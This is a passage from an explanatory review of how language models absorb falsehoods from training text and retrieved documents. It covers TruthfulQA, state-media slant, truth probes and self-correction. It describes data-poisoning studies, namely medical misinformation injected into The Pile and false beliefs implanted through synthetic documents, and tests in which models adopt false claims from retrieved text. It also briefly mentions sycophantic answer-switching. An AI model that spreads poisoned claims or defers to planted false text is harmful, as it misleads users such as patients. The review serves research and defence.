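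Two experiments had seemed to support that last claim. In one of them, each problem's error followed one of several false rules, chosen at random. Going from one rule to two raised the correct solution's win rate from 47% to 79%, but its share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The second rule had only split the false probability between two strings, so the higher win rate is not strong evidence that complicated falsehoods lose.

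The other experiment took an offset from a table that the model would have to memorise and added it to a product. At the largest size, as the table grew from 1 entry to 64, the correct solution's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% against the error in the corpus but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% against all the possible errors.

This experiment also produced an exception. With only one entry in the table, the false rule always adds the same number, so it is consistent and the correct solution should have had no advantage. But the correct solution had 55.6% of the probability at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. The rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the working correct, which may matter, but Krestnikov has not tested this. So not every consistent false rule survives training, and we don't yet know what decides which ones do.

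### Predictable errors and frequent errors

In a later experiment, Krestnikov kept the set of possible errors fixed and changed only how errors were chosen from it. In one condition the choice was random. In another, it depended on the last digit of a number in the problem, a pattern the model could learn. The models had 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The correct solution's share was 55% to 57% with random errors, about 50% with a single false rule, and 43% to 45% with errors that the model could learn to predict.

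This suggests that the result depends on whether the model can predict the error from the problem, rather than on how complicated the error is. It doesn't show that the model came to prefer the false system. The 474-million-parameter model still gave the correct solution 65% of the probability split between it and the particular false solution used in the corpus. The low share may reflect less confidence in the correct solution, and the saved results can't separate the two explanations.

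How often a consistent error appears strongly affects whether a model learns it. When the false rule produced 60% of the solutions, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when it produced 80%, the model did so in 90%. Pairwise comparison is fair here because there is only one false solution. Scattered errors have less influence, even when they outnumber correct solutions. With one correct solution and four random errors per problem, a model that copied frequencies would give the correct one 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36%.

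Users benefit when errors in the training text are split among different wrong answers, because the model then prints the correct answer more often, even if it has no preference for truth. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of new problems correctly, compared with 35.5% for models trained with a consistent false rule.

These models are small by current standards, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones. Mathematics is also unusually convenient to test because a program can list every possible error. In a test on Wikipedia paragraphs with one name swapped, there were about 2,800 possible false versions, and even a model trained only on correct text assigned 5.6% of the probability to the correct version. Only the result for consistent errors clearly carried over from mathematics. When half of the training text had every "France" replaced with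 "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo", models chose the original paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs.

### Popular misconceptions

Popular myths are a good example of consistent error, since people who believe one tend to repeat the same version. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. They used the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that are likely given the training text. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human with internet access.

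Larger models generally gave fewer truthful answers. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. If myths are common in the training text, a model that fits the text better should repeat more of them. To check whether the larger models were struggling with the wording, Lin and colleagues tested ordinary trivia questions phrased in the same way, and the larger models did better than the small ones.

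The 58% is a poor measure of how often GPT-3 repeated myths in ordinary use, because Lin and colleagues filtered more than half of the set to remove questions that it consistently answered correctly. They also counted "No comment" as truthful, so part of the smaller models' advantage came from giving answers with little content. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative.

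Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) note in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that later work found truthfulness starts to rise again beyond a certain model size. Fitting web text more closely therefore does not inevitably make a model repeat myths.

### Learning which authors tend to be right

Joshi and colleagues propose that a model could learn to separate truth from myth without anyone labelling the text. Web pages come from authors with different beliefs and styles, and a model predicts a page better if it infers what kind of author wrote it. If authors who are right about vaccines also tend to be right about other things and write alike, the model can learn them as a group, which Joshi and colleagues call a persona. A model that continues text in the truthful persona could then answer correctly even on topics where most of the training text is wrong.

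This was not possible in Krestnikov's corpora, because the correct and false solutions had the same format and no author. Joshi and colleagues built a corpus in which each line named an author and gave an equation. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, a symbol's true meaning might be addition and its false meaning subtraction, so applying it to 3 and 2 gives either 5 or 1.

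In one version of this corpus, some authors used the true meaning of nearly every operator and others used the false meaning. A new author, G, used three operators correctly and never used a fourth. The trained model treated G as reliable on the fourth operator too. In another version, each author was right about a different set of operators, so there was no group of reliable authors to learn. The model then usually gave G the false meaning of the fourth operator, because the author most similar to G had been wrong about it. Both versions contained the true meaning of every operator, but the model could generalize from it only when the same authors tended to be right across operators.

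Joshi and colleagues also examined the internal activity of the model trained on reliable and unreliable authors. Just before the model answered, a simple classifier could recover both the true and the false answer from this activity, whichever kind of author the line named. The model seems to compute both answers and then output the one that fits the author, which would explain why a little extra training can change how truthful a model is.

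They tested this on Alpaca, an early chatbot-style model, by training it further on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions. Human graders then judged 58% of its answers to unrelated questions truthful, up from 32%. Training on false answers reduced the figure to 7%, and training on ordinary trivia did not help. Some of the gain may come from the model learning to answer "no", which is often right in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers made little difference (54% to 59%, within the margin of error), while training on false ones lowered the score to 31%. So the evidence that an untruthful persona carries over to new material is stronger than the evidence that a truthful one does.

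Joshi and colleagues don't know which features define the truthful group, and these could include style as well as accuracy. Krestnikov cites research by Li and colleagues in which models trained on conflicting texts followed the more formal and better-written ones. A model could therefore repeat a carefully written falsehood because it resembles text from reputable sources. Learning which authors tend to be right is useful, but the model is still predicting what such an author would write, not separating "A wrote X" from "X is true".

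### Current models

Recent models reject most false claims put to them directly, though the tests are small. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), a study of scientific fact-checking, tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B on ten false claims from 2025 and 2026, and all three labelled most of them incorrect. In a July 2026 experiment described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, popular chatbots with live web search debunked about three-quarters of false narratives spread by foreign states.

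Small models still get questions about old myths wrong. In *TriEval* (2026), Mistral 7B answered 63% of 30 TruthfulQA questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 40%. The most widely repeated myths caused the most errors. Claude Haiku scored zero, but only because it wrote explanations where the grading program expected a single letter.

High scores can also mislead, because a model can do well on questions about myths by picking whichever answer sounds like a denial. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tries to remove such clues by using false answers with a fixed number of negations and hedges.

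### State media in the training text

A government that controls its country's press can make a large body of text give the same version of events. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traced how such text reaches chatbots. The researchers compared Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with these articles, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning particular political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%.

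Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread to other sites, so a model trained on them would often lack the clearest clue to who first wrote the text.

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes answers by giving Llama 2, an open model with little Chinese in its training data, additional pretraining on government-scripted articles, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary Chinese web text. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. The other two collections had weaker effects. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After additional pretraining on all 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China is a democracy.

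Results from commercial models are consistent with this. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They rated the answer from the Chinese question as more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, and saw no difference on questions that weren't about China. The gap was no smaller in larger models. When another language model judged the answers, the figure was 73% for GPT-3.5 and 84% for GPT-4o.

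The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Where the press is less free, models described the government more favourably in the national language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the descriptions differed little or were slightly more favourable in English. These audits used models from 2023 and 2024, but Waight and colleagues have since repeated the main ones with newer models on a companion site.

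The comparison between countries is only a correlation, and people writing in a language may view its home country more kindly without state influence. The Llama experiment supports both explanations, since ordinary Chinese web text made answers more favourable and scripted text had a larger effect. Nobody outside the companies can remove state media from a commercial model's training data and see what changes. The study also measures favourable slant rather than falsehood. It doesn't compare the slant in the answers with the slant in the training text, so it is evidence that models inherit slant, but not that they amplify it.

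### Rare falsehoods in medical text

A falsehood can affect a model even when it is rare in the training set as a whole. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a widely used training dataset. When they replaced 0.001% of the tokens with medical misinformation, the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. This is probably because the effect depends on the falsehood's share of the text about a particular question, which can be large even when its share of the whole dataset is tiny.

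The corrupted models scored as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the damage. Alber and colleagues caught 92% of the harmful content by checking the models' answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. Because the database is separate from the training text, repeating a claim in that text doesn't make it more likely to pass the check.

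### A test of consistent and scattered falsehood

If Krestnikov's main result applies to ordinary language, a falsehood repeated in the same form should be harder to filter out than the same number of errors that contradict each other. Waight and colleagues similarly suggest that institutions influence models most when they produce a lot of text, phrase their key ideas consistently and use a language scarce in the training data. But their experiments did not vary consistency on its own, so the scripted articles may have been more effective because they were more consistent or because they praised the government more.

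An experiment could separate these by giving an open model extra training on invented events. Half the documents about each event would state its true date. The rest would all give the same wrong date in a consistent condition, and many different wrong dates in a scattered condition. A model that only copies frequencies would give the true date half the probability in both conditions. If Krestnikov's result carries over, the true date should get about half in the consistent condition and somewhat more in the scattered one. If it got the same share in both, that would suggest that scattering the errors helps large models only by splitting the remaining probability among many wrong dates. Dates are easy to list, so this test would avoid most of the difficulty of counting false versions in prose.

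If the prediction is right, a training-data filter that looks for claims on which documents disagree would catch scattered errors but miss a coordinated campaign. Adding text that contradicts the campaign may work better. According to NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers about false narratives once the articles enter the training data.

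Krestnikov found tentative evidence in the same direction. When problems with a consistent false rule also included a check that tied the answer to another area of mathematics, the 86-million-parameter model preferred the correct solution in 60.5% of pairs, compared with 51.4% without the checks. However, Krestnikov did not measure this with the more reliable share.

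## Can a language model check its own statements?

A falsehood that a model has learned would do little harm if the model could catch it before stating it. Philosophers and linguists have disagreed since before ChatGPT about whether a language model can do this. Researchers can now test parts of their arguments by examining what happens inside a model as it processes true or false sentences, and by asking models to review their own answers.

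### What prediction can teach

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, and the phrase became a slogan for sceptics. Sceptics argue that meaning connects words to things outside language, and that a model trained only on text gets only the words. Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated this in 2020 with a thought experiment about a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders. The octopus learns to imitate either of them in small talk. But when a bear attacks one islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

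In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan points out that a language model produces fact and fiction in the same way. It completes a sentence about the first person on the Moon with "Neil Armstrong", and one about where Frodo Baggins went home to with "the Shire", because both are likely continuations. Shanahan thinks that telling truth from falsehood requires revising beliefs in the light of evidence about the world, which a language model can't do on its own. In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater add that the same process produces a model's true and false statements. They call its output "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth.

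The opposing view is that training rewards good predictions, however the network arrives at them. Suppose the training text includes thousands of marked arithmetic tests, with a tick or a cross after each sum. There are too many possible sums to memorise, so a network that can work out 37 + 15 will predict the marks better than one that can't. Predicting this text well requires checking the sums. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes the personas that Joshi and colleagues studied as extending a similar argument, which Andreas made in 2022.

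I think the second view is right about the logic. Training rewards prediction, but that doesn't determine what the finished network can compute, so "cannot verify" doesn't follow from "trained to predict". But the argument only shows that a model could learn to check things. A model trained on marked tests also learns to predict the marks, including any mistakes that all the markers share, which are much like the consistent false rules in Krestnikov's experiments.

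*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports a small experiment on a model trained only to predict Classical Chinese text. The model's perplexity, a measure of how improbable it finds a text, was 2.39 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones. Its answers did not express this difference as doubt. It used more phrases of uncertainty on questions it could answer, because these phrases are a rhetorical convention in classical writing. The model had clearly stored facts through prediction alone, but a model can also assign high probability to popular myths, so showing that it represents truth requires separating truth from likelihood.

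### Reading truth from a model's internal activity

As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers represents each token as a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B). A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates a property of the sentence from that list. To build one, researchers run statements labelled true or false through the model and record the numbers, usually at the final full stop, where the model has processed the whole statement.

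Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used a particularly simple probe. They averaged the lists for the true statements ($\mu^+$) and for the false ones ($\mu^-$), and took the difference as a "truth direction":

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\cdot x}}$$

Here $x$ is the list for a new statement, measured from the overall average. In a model with only two numbers per token, true statements might average (3, 1) and false ones (1, 1). The direction is then (2, 0), so the probe ignores the second number. A new statement at (2.8, 4) is (0.8, 3) from the overall average. Its score is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and the probe gives it an 83% probability of being true.

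Marks and Tegmark tested this on Llama 2 models, using simple statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, and which of two numbers is larger. In the two bigger models, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words. Those statements have little in common with the training examples apart from being true or false.

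The researchers separated truth from likelihood in two ways. First, they added "not" to statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. Truth and probability were negatively correlated in these negated sentences (−0.63 for cities and −0.89 for Spanish words), so a probe that detected only likelihood would tend to label true sentences false and false ones true. Second, they trained probes on text with no factual content that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did worse than chance on some of the true and false statements.

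A probe might still pick up something that the model never uses. To test this, Marks and Tegmark added the truth direction to the model's activity while it processed a false statement, then measured how far this moved its output towards "TRUE". On a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is the full difference between false and true statements, adding their best-performing direction in the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.81, and subtracting it from true statements scored 0.95. This is weaker evidence that the direction represents truth rather than likelihood, because a direction learned from likely and unlikely text also scored 0.68 on false statements. The test used statements about Spanish translations without negation, for which truth and likelihood nearly coincide.

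The experiments did not separate truth from widespread belief. Marks and Tegmark deliberately used uncontroversial statements, so a probe for "most educated people believe this" would have given the same results. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared false statements that people in some past era believed with false statements that they did not, and found that the direction separating the two groups was almost unrelated to the truth direction. This suggests that the truth direction does not track what people used to believe. But modern texts usually describe those beliefs as mistaken, so the direction could still track what most of the training text asserts.

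### How far truth probes carry over

Results since 2025 suggest that no single probe detects truth in general. Most are reported as AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France." The probe ranked negated sentences almost exactly backwards in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B but handled them well in the middle layers. It worked poorly on statements that take several steps to check, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) likewise found that probes transfer among tests of factual recall but generally not to other tasks. In medicine, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness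 to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that changes of style did little harm, but negation and new sources of text caused failures.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tries to reconcile the good results with the bad ones by proposing that models have some truth directions that work across many subjects and others that work for only one. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds, transferred well to the other four. But they scored only about 0.55 at detecting sycophancy, where the model dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the kinds of data did well on all of them, so a general direction exists. However, pushing the model's activity along that direction made its answers slightly worse,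 which suggests the model may not use this information when it answers.

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested common probes on 16 open models. The probes did not find a reliable, transferable direction for truth in the models' internal activations, and they sometimes did worse than asking the model directly.

For learned falsehoods, the most important question is whether probes detect truth at all. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that probes mainly detect whether the model is recalling something. A model that has learned little about Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. A model might also state that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because the two names often appear together in its training text. The second error comes from the same learned association that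 leads the model to state correctly that Obama worked there.

Cheang and colleagues sorted errors into unsupported guesses and errors based on a learned association. They did this by blocking the flow of information from the person's name and measuring how much the model's prediction changed. On Llama 3 8B, detection methods scored 0.86 to 0.93 at separating unsupported guesses from correct answers, but only 0.48 to 0.69 for association errors. Training the model to decline worked on 82% of the guesses and 33% of the association errors. For the most popular subjects, association errors made up 14% of all answers.

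Hicks, Humphries and Slater are therefore partly right that one process produces both truth and falsehood. Their claim roughly fits the Obama type of error, but an unsupported guess looks different inside the model.

### Correct answers that models do not give

Probes have also found correct answers that models rarely or never produce. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three open models, then scored every answer in several ways. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs, each made up of one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer scored higher. Here are Gemma 2 9B's scores for the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine:

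| Answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" when asked | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

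The model would usually answer "BMW". Asking the model to judge each answer helps, but doesn't distinguish Volvo Buses from BMW Group. The probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones.

On average, the probe's knowledge score was 40% higher than the best score achieved without access to the model's internals. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For about 7% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. But using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

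Some apparent cases of hidden knowledge can be explained by a misplaced threshold between answers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters that answered "YES" to every question and so scored exactly 50%. Its preference for "YES" varied with the evidence but never fell low enough to change the answer to "NO". Moving the threshold would recover the information. This doesn't explain Gekhman and colleagues' results, because they only compared answers to the same question, and adding a constant to every answer's score wouldn't change the ranking.

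The probe needs training on answers that someone has already labelled right or wrong. So the experiment shows that the network contains the information, but finding it required an outside standard of truth.

Models can also fail to use knowledge that they state in another conversation. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, give the example of a model asked for a politician born in New York City. It wrongly names Hillary Clinton, although it gives her correct birthplace when asked separately. Yang and Jia collected many such errors from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and let each model continue writing after its wrong answer. The best model took back about 26% of them, and the worst took back 1.5% on one set of questions.

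Just after a model gives a wrong answer, truth probes usually classify that answer as correct, even though the same model says it is wrong when asked separately. When Yang and Jia pushed the model's activity in the "false" direction, it took back more than 70% of its answers, including right ones. Pushing the activity in the "true" direction reduced retractions almost to zero. The signal that the probes measure therefore affects what these models do next, but it isn't a reliable guide to the truth, or even to what the model has learned.

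### Judging an answer and producing one

If models judge answers better than they produce them, asking a model to judge its own answer could still catch mistakes. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested whether models are better at judging, using invented facts, such as a drug called Hoibalbali that cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight open models on sentences stating these facts, then compared how well the models named the cure with how well they accepted the right name and rejected a wrong one.

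All the models learned to judge answers before they learned to produce them. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to name the cure collapsed, while their ability to judge it declined more slowly. One likely reason is that judging only requires choosing between two words, while producing an answer requires getting a whole sequence of tokens right. Accuracy can overstate how well a model judges, because a model that always says "yes" is 90% accurate if only one in ten suggested answers is wrong.

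GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern on real facts from 2002 to 2024. For poorly covered events, the models could neither state the right value nor judge whether a given value was right. With more coverage they could judge values but not state them, and with enough coverage they could do both. The S&P 500's closing prices reached this last stage earlier than basketball scores did. Winning lottery numbers, which few people write about, never fully reached it.

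Davidson and colleagues call judging whether a statement is true "verification", but a model that judges from training alone is recognising a claim rather than testing it. In their last experiment, they replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one and continued training. The models began giving the new answer, but accepted both answers when asked to judge them. The training text had never said that the old answer was wrong. Real updates often leave this out too. An article about a new prime minister, for example, rarely adds that the previous one no longer holds the office. A check based on such memory will often fail to reject outdated claims.

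### When a second look helps

Self-correction means asking a model to review and revise its own answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that models of the time could not improve their reasoning this way without outside feedback. Some earlier successes had depended on telling the model which answers were wrong.

Revision helps only if it repairs more answers than it breaks. Suppose a share $a$ of the first answers is right, and revision fixes a share $f$ of the wrong answers and spoils a share $h$ of the right ones. The new accuracy is

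$$a' = a(1-h) + (1-a)f$$

which is an improvement only when $(1-a)f > ah$. If the first answers are 90% accurate, revision must be more than nine times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested newer models on several kinds of task. In their logic puzzles, the model had to choose true or false for each variable so that every condition in a formula held. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check by substitution. The other task in this table is a set of multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. The figures are percentages of all questions:

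| Model | Puzzles: wrong to right | Puzzles: right to wrong | Exam: wrong to right | Exam: right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 | 2.1 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 | 0.4 | 15.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro (3 on puzzles, 2.5 on exam) | 3.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

All five models improved on both tasks, so the 2023 finding no longer holds in general. But the exam results look more like guessing again than checking. Claude Haiku 4.5 first answered only 11% of the exam questions correctly, then changed most of those answers to wrong ones (8.5% of all questions). Its accuracy still rose to 13.5% because it changed even more wrong answers to right ones. On the puzzles, it changed none of its right answers to wrong ones.

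The puzzles are different because the evidence is in the question. Substituting values into the formula can show that a solution fails, regardless of what anyone has claimed about it. This meets the definition of verification and is a clear counterexample to the claim that language models can only predict. Some of the improvement may come from having a second attempt, since Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with other ways of using the same effort. But a second attempt alone wouldn't easily explain why the models changed so few right answers to wrong ones.

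In a separate reasoning benchmark, self-correction also helped most on tasks where answers were easier to check. It had little effect, or made answers worse, on tasks such as recommending films, which require little reasoning or checking.

### What reasoning training changed

Reasoning models learn, largely through reinforcement learning, to write out their working before they answer, which can help with tasks such as counting letters. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta AI performed similarly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. DeepSeek-R1 counted correctly by spelling the word out and noting whether each letter was a D.

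Because the model receives tokens instead of letters, it still has to recall how each token is spelled. But spelling is easier to recall than the number of Ds in an unusual name, and once the letters are written out, the model can go through them one at a time. This procedure can still introduce errors. The spelling that Kalai and colleagues print from R1's reasoning leaves out an E, so it has only seven letters. The omission didn't affect the number of Ds, but it would have made a count of the Es wrong.

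R1 succeeded by working carefully towards an answer rather than by catching a mistake afterwards, and this seems typical. *First Try Matters* (2025) separated the reasoning that leads to a model's first answer from the reflection that follows, and found that the reflection mostly confirmed that answer. Training on examples with a lot of reflection raised accuracy by improving the first answers.

*FoE* (2026) also found that reflection removes few errors on its own. When the researchers inserted a message signalling an early mistake in a model's first solution, the model truly corrected the mistake in 67.1% of cases and only appeared to correct it in another 32.4%. A model can therefore fix many of its mistakes once they are pointed out but still have trouble noticing them, which is the most important part of checking when nobody else knows the answer.

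### Errors that the answer and the check share

A model can check a formula or a spelling by working through it, but this doesn't help with a question such as where a politician was born. If the model has no documents, it can only check its answer against the same memory that produced it. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong. An independent check that catches 80% of errors would leave 4. But suppose 15 of the 20 errors come from falsehoods in the model's memory. The model's own check misses these because it relies on the same memory. Even if it catches 4 of the other 5, 16 errors remain.

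Using a second model to check the first is of limited help. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of similar-sized models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. Some of this overlap would happen by chance, but it leaves fewer questions on which one model could correct the other. The paper also tested whether a model's own internal activity predicts its mistakes better than another model's activity does. Where the models disagreed, the model's own activity was a slightly better predictor on factual questions (by about 5%) but no better in mathematics. So a model's internal activity holds only a little extra information about whether its factual answers are right.

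The most direct test is to train a model on a false claim and then ask it to check that claim. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* by training Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that supported a false claim, mixed with ordinary web text. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They repeated this with 24 claims of varying plausibility.

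The model usually kept the false claim when challenged. Telling it that its training had included something false, and that it should reason from first principles, only slightly reduced its agreement with the claim. It typically failed to find the error in a text that made the claim, and it held its position through a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. More reasoning did not help either. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model with the same kind of false memory, considered the usual advice to bake at 350°F and still chose 450°F.

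Slocum and colleagues also applied standard truth probes, which generally classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. These probes mostly follow the training text when it disagrees with the truth, which partly answers the question that Marks and Tegmark left open.

A specially trained probe distinguished most of the implanted falsehoods from real facts, but not the most plausible ones. It may have detected something other than falsehood, since the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

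The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The model used this law when solving physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Gravity appears throughout physics and astronomy, so a false law of gravity conflicts with much else that the model has learned, and a check against memory can catch it. Such a check is much less likely to catch a false claim about a golfer's contract or an oven temperature, which conflicts with little else.

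## How does a model weigh retrieved documents against its memory and against each other?

A language model can rarely catch a false claim by checking it against the same memory that supplied it. Searching adds documents as evidence, but some correct a mistake in the model's memory and others are wrong where its memory was right. A reliable system has to accept the corrections and resist the errors, usually without any label to tell them apart.

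A fair test of how a model weighs documents against its memory has to include cases where the document is right and the memory is wrong, as well as cases where the reverse is true. A model that always copied its documents would get a perfect score on the first kind and fail the second, while a model that ignored them would do the opposite.

### How a document shifts an answer

Adding a document to a model's input changes the probability of every possible answer. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured these changes in twelve open models over more than ten million trials. They compared the odds of a suggested answer $v$ over another answer $y$, before and after a message suggested $v$:

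$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(y)} = w\,\log\frac{q(v)}{q(y)} + s$$

Here $q$ is the model's probability before the message, $p$ is its probability afterwards, $s$ is the shift the message adds, and $w$ is the weight given to the earlier odds. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, requires $w = 1$.

On arithmetic problems, $w$ was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models tested. Suppose a model favours the right answer over a wrong one by 9 to 1, and a document triples the odds of the wrong one. With $w = 1$, the odds of the wrong answer rise from 1/9 to 1/3, a probability of 25% if we count only these two answers. With $w = 0.4$, they become $(1/9)^{0.4} \times 3 \approx 1.25$, or 55%. The measured shifts were far larger than a tripling. The natural logarithm of the odds shifted by 7 to 36, and a shift of 7 multiplies the odds by about 1,100.

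The probability a model had given an answer beforehand still had some influence, so models were most easily persuaded by errors they already tended to make. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own most common wrong answer in 65% of trials, compared with 6% for comparable wrong answers. If this carries over from arithmetic to web pages, a model will be especially likely to accept a misconception it has already learned when a page repeats it.

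### ClashEval

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested how six models of the time weighed a retrieved text against their memory. They wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places, each with a text containing the answer. They then replaced the answer in the text with errors of different sizes, multiplying most numbers by between 0.1 and 10 and moving years by up to a century. Miami might become Fort Lauderdale (a slight change), the invented city of Marisole (a significant one) or "Miameme" (a comical one).

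Each model answered with and without the text. These are the results where either its memory or the text was right, but not both:

| Model | Text wrong: followed the text | Text wrong: kept its right answer | Text right: followed the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% |
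| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% |

GPT-4o gave up a correct answer for a false text 61% of the time. Claude Opus did so about half as often, yet both models followed correct texts 90% of the time. Resisting bad documents therefore didn't require ignoring good ones. (The paper's prose gives Claude Opus a rate of 15.7%, half the figure in its table, apparently because the lower figure also counts the cases in which the text was right.)

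Models followed a false text less often when its answer was further from the truth. This tendency protects best against blatant errors. A text that gives ten times the correct dose of a drug is easier to reject than one that gives 1.2 times the dose, but the smaller error could still matter to a patient.

Models were also somewhat less likely to follow the text when they were more confident in their own answer. For each rise of 10 percentage points in the probability of that answer, the rate at which they followed the text fell by 1 to 4.5 points. Even with a fall of 4.5 points each time, going from no confidence to complete confidence would lower the rate by only 45 points. Adding four more documents made GPT-4o and Claude Opus less likely to adopt the false answer, but it also lowered their overall accuracy.

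### Later tests of the same conflict

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, ran a similar test on newer models. The test had 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. Before each question, a sentence stated a wrong answer as fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

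These rates aren't directly comparable with ClashEval's, because the test apparently included many questions that the models could not answer from memory. A model with no stored information about an obscure film has little basis for rejecting the only evidence about its director. But on the most popular third of the subjects, four of the five models still followed the false sentence at least 94% of the time. The format may explain some of this, since a model could treat a bare statement before a question as something the user wants it to assume.

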